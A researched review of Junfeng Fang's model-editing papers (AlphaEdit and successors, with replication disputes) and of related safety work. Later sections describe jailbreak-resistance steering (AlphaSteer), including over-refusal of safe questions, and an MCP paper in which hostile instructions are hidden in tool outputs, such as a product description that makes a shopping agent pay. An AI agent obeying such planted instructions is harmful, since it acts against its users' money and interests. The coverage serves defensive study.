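The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about how AlphaEdit performs on CounterFact. The unedited model already scored at chance on that benchmark, and after "The capital of France is" it gave "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris". But it wrote fluent and accurate text when prompted normally, so the test was probably measuring it incorrectly. The failure on Gemma-2 is more convincing. Suresh and Hariharan found and fixed a similar fault in the Gemma-2 test, after which the unedited model gave "Paris" a much higher probability.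 Editing still cut the model's ZsRE efficacy from 10.85 to 0.43. Their explanation is that Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the hidden representation, whereas AlphaEdit's calculation assumes simple addition. This is plausible, but they did not test a corrected version.

In an appendix to the original paper, Fang and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit on the first Gemma and phi-1.5. It beat MEMIT and RECT on both, but its generalization scores on CounterFact were only 67.83 and 65.12, respectively, an early sign that it might work less well on other models.

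### Thousands more edits

Fang and colleagues stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan went on to 10,000 and measured efficacy on CounterFact along the way:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |

All four models perform at chance after 5,000 edits, but GPT-J recovers almost completely after another 5,000. It would be strange for more edits to repair a broken model, and GPT-J's scores on general language tests declined only gradually over the same range. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or the result of a fault in the evaluation.

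Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time and required the new answer to be the model's top choice. After 5,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, efficacy was 95.9 for GPT-J and zero for LLaMA3. The collapse of LLaMA3 appears in both studies and is probably real, while the dip in GPT-J at 5,000 edits looks like an error in the replication. LLaMA3 also lost much of its general ability in the replication, where its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of whether it refuses the right requests dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

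In Liu and colleagues' tests, MEMIT did better than AlphaEdit on LLaMA3, with an efficacy of 87.1 after 5,000 edits, but worse on GPT-J, with 74.5. Their version of MEMIT includes the $K_p$ term, which protects earlier edits. They argue that this term also protects general ability by stopping successive changes from accumulating in the same directions. In one comparison, all three of their models broke within 2,000 edits without the term and kept an efficacy above 95 with it.

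So the $K_p$ term may account for a good part of AlphaEdit's success, and the projection may contribute less than the paper implies. Fang and colleagues include the term in their printed MEMIT formula. But in their experiment, MEMIT scored only 65.65 on LLaMA3 after 2,000 edits, even on an easier measure, so they may have run a version without the term. The difference in batch size could also help explain the low score.

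Liu and colleagues' own method, BetaEdit, keeps the projection and restores the penalty for disturbing $K_0$ to limit the leaks. It also recomputes the null space every 1,000 edits to account for the facts edited so far. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, BetaEdit's efficacy was 73.2 on LLaMA3, where AlphaEdit and MEMIT both scored zero, and 86.0 on GPT-J, where AlphaEdit scored 82.6. BetaEdit depends on each edit having a different subject, which is true of the benchmarks but would often be false in practice.

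### The case for plain fine-tuning

A more basic challenge is that specialised editing methods may be unnecessary. Papers on editing, including AlphaEdit, usually report that fine-tuning does badly. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to researchers training the model on one fact until it was learned, then moving to the next without returning, so that later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times in small batches. Changing only the order of training raised one fine-tuning method's success on LLaMA3 from 75.3% to 99.7% for 1,000 ZsRE facts. In slides for an ICLR 2026 talk of the same title, Yang (2026) used AlphaEdit's fine-tuning comparison as an example of the earlier practice.

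Yang and colleagues then built a method called LocFT-BF, which fine-tunes one layer or part of one. They compared it with AlphaEdit and others after 3,000 edits, and required the model to generate the new answer in full. On ZsRE, with general ability averaged over five tests, they found:

| Model | Edit success, AlphaEdit | Edit success, LocFT-BF | Ability, unedited | Ability, AlphaEdit | Ability, LocFT-BF |
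|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 64.50 | 98.97 | 57.26 | 54.71 | 57.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.30 | 98.93 | 44.82 | 15.13 | 42.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.70 | 98.87 | 58.52 | 16.31 | 59.07 |

AlphaEdit holds up on LLaMA3 but severely damages the other two models. LocFT-BF was over 40 times faster on LLaMA3, at 0.27 seconds per edit against 12.3. LocFT-BF later handled 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights, with 99.8% success and a loss of about two points in general ability. AlphaEdit scored higher on one measure, CounterFact's altered prompts, with 39.90 against 33.23 on LLaMA3 and 18.10 against 11.77 on Qwen2.5. Yang and colleagues report that LocFT-BF overtook AlphaEdit there once they added the kind of varied training prompts AlphaEdit uses.

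The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, because LocFT-BF sees all 3,000 facts together and can return to each, whereas sequential editing assumes that facts arrive over time. Yang and colleagues reply that LocFT-BF is fast enough to keep the old edits and retrain on the full set as it grows. That seems right for most uses, though it changes the problem AlphaEdit was designed to solve. Yang and colleagues also chose the layers for LocFT-BF by testing on the same three models, while the settings in AlphaEdit's paper cover neither Mistral nor Qwen. Poor settings could explain part of AlphaEdit's failure, especially as the replication had good results on a smaller Qwen2.5 model.

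Yang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning almost any part of any layer could teach the model the new facts, though the choice of layer affected how it handled paraphrases and its general ability. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has found where the model stored the fact. The finding also weakens the case for checking neuron attributions with edits, as Fang had done with NAM, unless edits elsewhere in the model work clearly less well.

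## Editing, steering and safety research, 2025 to 2026

Fang's other editing papers propose ways to make edits longer, faster or less damaging. Two of the safety papers reuse AlphaEdit's null-space projection for other purposes.

### Changing fewer neurons

In the same month as AlphaEdit, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024) posted a second method for reducing the damage from sequential editing. The method, described in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, changes only some of the weights in each edited matrix. The paper was published at ACL in 2025, with Fang as second of eight authors.

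Their method, NSE, starts from the key for the new fact. The numbers in the key are the activations of the feed-forward block's neurons, and NSE selects the fewest neurons whose activations add up to a set share of the total. If four neurons had activations of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the share was 80%, NSE would select the first two and change only the weights attached to them. It also computes each new value with the model's original weights, because using the already edited ones made the model deteriorate over many rounds. Finally, it repeats any edit that has not worked.

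Jiang and colleagues report that NSE did much better at sequential editing than MEMIT and other methods that change weights. The 2024 version of the paper does not compare NSE with AlphaEdit. NSE also adds each round's edits to the facts it protects, a safeguard that Liu and colleagues later found very important. Some of the gain may therefore come from this safeguard rather than from the choice of neurons.

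### AnyEdit and long answers

In AlphaEdit, the new answer is usually a word or two, and changing one token's hidden representation is enough to produce it. In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) wanted to edit longer answers, such as a paragraph, a mathematical derivation or a block of code. Fang is second of eight authors and one of two corresponding authors on the paper, which appeared at ICML, another major machine-learning conference.

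Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why editing one token is not enough. The unedited model often gives a piece of code or mathematics a very low probability, so a single edit would have to change the output a lot. The effect of the edit also fades with distance and is small a hundred tokens later. Tests with MEMIT on LLaMA3 support both points. Jiang and colleagues call this limit the "efficacy barrier" and state it as a proposition, but the proposition only defines the success rate of single-token editing. The evidence that the rate is low comes from the experiments.

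AnyEdit splits the answer up and edits one token for each piece:

1. Divide the new answer $Y$ into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$, either by a fixed number of tokens or at the ends of sentences.
2. For each chunk, take the last token before it. For the first chunk this is the end of the question, and for later ones it is the end of the previous chunk.
3. Give the model the question and the earlier chunks, and adjust that token's hidden representation until the model is likely to write the next chunk.
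4. Change the weights so that the chosen tokens produce their adjusted representations, using the same kind of calculation as MEMIT.

The paper justifies this with the chain rule for mutual information, but the ordinary chain rule for probabilities shows the idea more simply. For a question $X$,

$\log P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})$

Making each chunk likely, given the ones before it, therefore makes the whole answer likely. The argument doesn't support the abstract's claim that AnyEdit can update any knowledge in a model, because step 4 still has to fit all the separately computed adjustments into the same weights.

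The main tests used UnKEBench, a set of questions with long answers. The ROUGE-L scores below measure how closely the model's wording matches the intended answer. UnKE is an earlier method that retrains a whole layer.

| Method | LLaMA3-8B, original question | LLaMA3-8B, paraphrase | Qwen2.5-7B, original question | Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 23.67 | 23.52 | 25.88 | 24.02 |
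| AlphaEdit | 26.59 | 25.92 | 42.77 | 38.26 |
| UnKE | 93.33 | 78.42 | 91.01 | 67.00 |
| AnyEdit | 92.96 | 95.60 | 94.89 | 79.98 |

AnyEdit does far better here than AlphaEdit, which barely improves on the unedited LLaMA3. But UnKE does about as well as AnyEdit on the original questions, even though Jiang and colleagues count it among the single-token methods. So AlphaEdit's poor results on long answers may be partly due to how few weights it changes. When AnyEdit also retrained a whole layer, its score on the original questions rose to 99.68 on LLaMA3.

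AnyEdit's advantage over UnKE is clearer on paraphrases, though it strangely scores higher on LLaMA3 for paraphrases than for the original wording. Its results are less favorable on the CounterFact portion of another benchmark, AKEW, where it scored 95.87 on LLaMA3 for the original questions and only 46.51 for paraphrases. The edited model seems to have learned to recite a text in reply to a particular question more than it has learned the text's content.

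Jiang and colleagues also built their own dataset, EditEverything, with poetry, news, code, mathematics and chemistry in entries of up to 458 tokens. MEMIT and AlphaEdit got much worse once the answer passed 30 tokens, while AnyEdit held steady. AnyEdit can also be combined with existing methods. Adding it to AlphaEdit raised the time per UnKEBench edit from about 17 seconds to 22. Jiang and colleagues did not design AnyEdit for sequential editing, so their paper doesn't show that it could add thousands of long answers to a model, as AlphaEdit can with short ones.

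In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) object to AnyEdit's fixed-length chunks, which can cut a line of code or a step of reasoning in half. Their version places the boundaries where the text changes unexpectedly, and they report better results on mathematics, code and stories. The original AnyEdit could already split text at sentence boundaries, which partly answers the objection for prose but helps less with code.

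### A network that writes the edits

AlphaEdit and AnyEdit do a slow calculation for every edit. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight change directly. Fang is seventh of eight authors on this ICML paper.

Earlier hypernetworks failed after about 100 edits because they had learned to edit one fixed model, and every edit changed that model. The new method, RLEdit, trains the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits. Each edit is scored on whether the new fact took hold, whether unrelated answers stayed the same, whether recent edits survived and how small the change was. At the end of the sequence, training adjusts the hypernetwork to raise the total score. Li and colleagues present this as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.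 The fit is fairly loose, since they differentiate the total score directly rather than relying on trial and error.

After 8,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA3, efficacy was 89.42 with RLEdit and 86.83 with AlphaEdit. RLEdit took 0.22 seconds per edit, including the hypernetwork's training, and AlphaEdit took 6.18 seconds. On Mistral-7B, RLEdit scored 71.12 and AlphaEdit scored zero.

In the later dispute over fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit failed on Mistral. Poor settings are a less likely explanation for their finding because a team including both of AlphaEdit's lead authors had already got much the same result. The results on Gemma-2 conflict, however. AlphaEdit scored 81.18 on the 9-billion-weight version, whereas Suresh and Hariharan's replication found almost complete failure on Gemma-2. They blamed a rescaling step that should have caused trouble in both studies.

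### Refusing harmful requests

At the end of the AlphaEdit paper, Fang and colleagues suggested that null-space projection could improve one ability, such as safety, without harming other abilities. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), on which Fang is fourth of nine authors, applied this idea to refusals.

AlphaSteer is a form of steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden representations while it runs, without changing its weights. To get a vector for refusal, researchers take the average hidden representation of prompts the model refused and subtract the average for prompts it answered. Adding the resulting vector $r$ makes the model refuse every prompt, even "Who created the Superman cartoon character?" Earlier methods refined the vector or added it only when a prompt looked harmful. With one method of the second kind, the model scored zero on both mathematics tests,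 apparently because the method misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests.

Sheng and colleagues compute a different vector for each prompt. If $h$ is the prompt's hidden representation, the steered version is

$h' = h + \lambda \tilde{\Delta} P h$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The matrix $P$ is a null-space projection, calculated as in AlphaEdit but from the hidden representations of harmless prompts in place of the keys of preserved facts. It reduces those representations to almost nothing, so the added vector almost vanishes whatever $\tilde{\Delta}$ is. The researchers then fit $\tilde{\Delta}$ by regression so that harmful prompts, after the same projection, produce something close to $r$.

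As an invented example, suppose a harmless prompt has the representation $(1,0)$ and a harmful one $(1,1)$. $P$ keeps only the second number, which leaves $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Any matrix turns $(0,0)$ into zero, so the harmless prompt passes through unchanged, while $\tilde{\Delta}$ can learn to turn $(0,1)$ into $r$. An ambiguous prompt at $(1,0.1)$ would be pushed a tenth as far. As in AlphaEdit, the protection is only approximate.

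Sheng and colleagues tested three models with 100 harmful questions, disguised by seven kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training). Their measure of general ability averages four tests, two of them on mathematics. The percentages were:

| Model | Version | Attacks refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | 48.00 | 67.1 |
| | Same vector for all prompts | 100.00 | 29.1 |
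| | AlphaSteer | 91.93 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsteered | 20.57 | 77.6 |
| | Same vector for all prompts | 100.00 | 19.7 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.29 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unsteered | 24.69 | 63.8 |
| | Same vector for all prompts | 99.37 | 2.4 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.20 | 62.4 |

These strong results support the projection better than some of the editing experiments do, because steering with nearly the same vector but no projection ruined all three models. One of the four ability tests uses safe questions that sound dangerous, where over-refusal should appear first. On these questions, AlphaSteer lowered the models' answer rate by one to three points. Protection was uneven on Llama, which refused only 63% of one kind of attack. The researchers did not test larger models or reasoning models, and they acknowledge that others could misuse the technique to weaken refusals.

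A later paper, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), presents a method that decides how strongly to steer at each token. It reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models, with AlphaSteer losing the most performance on Qwen2.5-7B. The new method's developers ran AlphaSteer themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Hallucinations in models that see

Fang has co-written several papers on hallucinations, in which a vision-language model describes objects that are not in the picture. The ACL Anthology's *Junfeng Fang* page lists two from 2025. One, on which he is fourth of nine authors, strengthens the parts of the attention blocks that respond most to the image. The other, on which he is last of seven, steers the model along directions associated with faithful descriptions.

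*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) returns to changing weights, with a method called MPD. Fang is second of seven authors and, with Xiangnan He, a corresponding author. MPD pairs each image with an accurate description and a hallucinated one, and records the hidden representations for both. It treats whatever lies outside the space of the accurate descriptions as the hallucination. Then it finds the weight vectors most closely aligned with the hallucination's directions and removes the matching component from them.

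Zhu and colleagues credit AlphaEdit for this last projection. AlphaEdit projects a change to the weights so that it avoids directions worth keeping, whereas MPD projects the weights themselves to delete directions that cause hallucinations. They report 23.4% fewer hallucinations with no extra computation when the model runs. The model keeps 97.4% of its general ability, which falls slightly short of the title's "without performance degradation". The method assumes that anything the accurate descriptions don't cover is false, so it would treat a true detail that appears only in the hallucinated version as part of the hallucination.

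The csauthors.net *Junfeng Fang* page also lists several papers on attacks against AI models. Safety researchers study such attacks partly to find weaknesses to fix.

### Published views

Fang's published opinions all seem to be statements written with co-authors, and most are short. In AlphaEdit's ethics statement, Fang and colleagues warn that changing stored knowledge could introduce false or harmful information. They call for "strict validation and oversight" but don't say who should provide it. RLEdit's statement uses almost the same words, and AnyEdit's makes a similar point about tampering, so the warning looks more like a standard notice than a developed position.

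*We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems* (Fang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is more of an argument. Fang is the first of six authors and contributed equally with Zijun Yao. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Earlier safety researchers mostly assumed two parties, a model and a user who might try to misuse it. MCP adds a third, the company or person running the tool, who may profit from misleading the agent. For instance, an online shop could hide instructions in a product description to make a shopping agent pay for something.

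The six authors tested eight models on 20 tasks with hostile instructions planted in the tools, and every model was vulnerable to at least one type of attack. Asking a model to spot malicious tools worked for plain attacks but missed some disguised ones. Having another model filter each tool's replies reduced the harm but sometimes removed information the agent needed.

The paper also disputes the view, which it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that better models will be safer anyway. It argues that the interactions between agents, users and outside services call for a deeper understanding of bad intentions, and cites its own experiments. But those experiments partly support LeCun's view, since all six types of attack succeeded less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o-mini, and less often on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-14B. The stronger models were still far from safe, with success rates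 of 16% to 26% on GPT-4o, so the results still support dedicated defences, but they weaken the argument against waiting for better models.

Most of the paper's recommendations are technical, such as better tests and training models to resist hostile tools, but the last is closer to governance. The paper proposes an international standard for auditing MCP services, certification in stages as a service passes more tests, and a shared system for reporting attacks, with responsibility shared among developers, service providers, regulators and users. It cites the cross-border influence of the EU's data protection law as a precedent, but does not say which body would set the standard or what would happen to services that fail.

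This appears to be the closest Fang has come to writing about governance. His publication lists include surveys of language model safety, including one on reasoning models where he is tenth of twelve authors, but no title on AI policy or large-scale risks such as losing control of advanced systems. Essays or interviews on those subjects may exist, but none is easy to find.

His NLPCC tutorial of August 2025, *Model Editing in LLMs: Advances and Challenges*, kept to the technical subject. He wrote the abstract, published by CCF, with Wanli Yang, a doctoral student at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who later led the paper making the case for plain fine-tuning. Fang and Yang call model editing "a promising lightweight approach" to wrong, outdated or biased knowledge. They also promise to cover reliable ways of testing edits and their wider effects. Yang's paper later challenged AlphaEdit and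 similar work on this issue.

### The EMNLP papers of 2026

Fang's four papers at EMNLP 2026, a leading conference on language processing, have little to do with editing facts. According to the abstracts on the ACL Anthology's *Junfeng Fang* page, one trains a model to predict how another model will grade its answers, using only 160 examples (Fang is third of four authors). ResMerge, where he is seventh of nine, combines several models trained by reinforcement learning into one. The other two are about agents. Unified Context Evolution, where he is fourth of seven, lets an agent build a library of lessons from past tasks, which raised its success rate in a simulated household from 75.4% to 96.3%. The last, where he is tenth of eleven, trains small agents to imitate a larger one, which takes some turns itself at first and gradually takes fewer.
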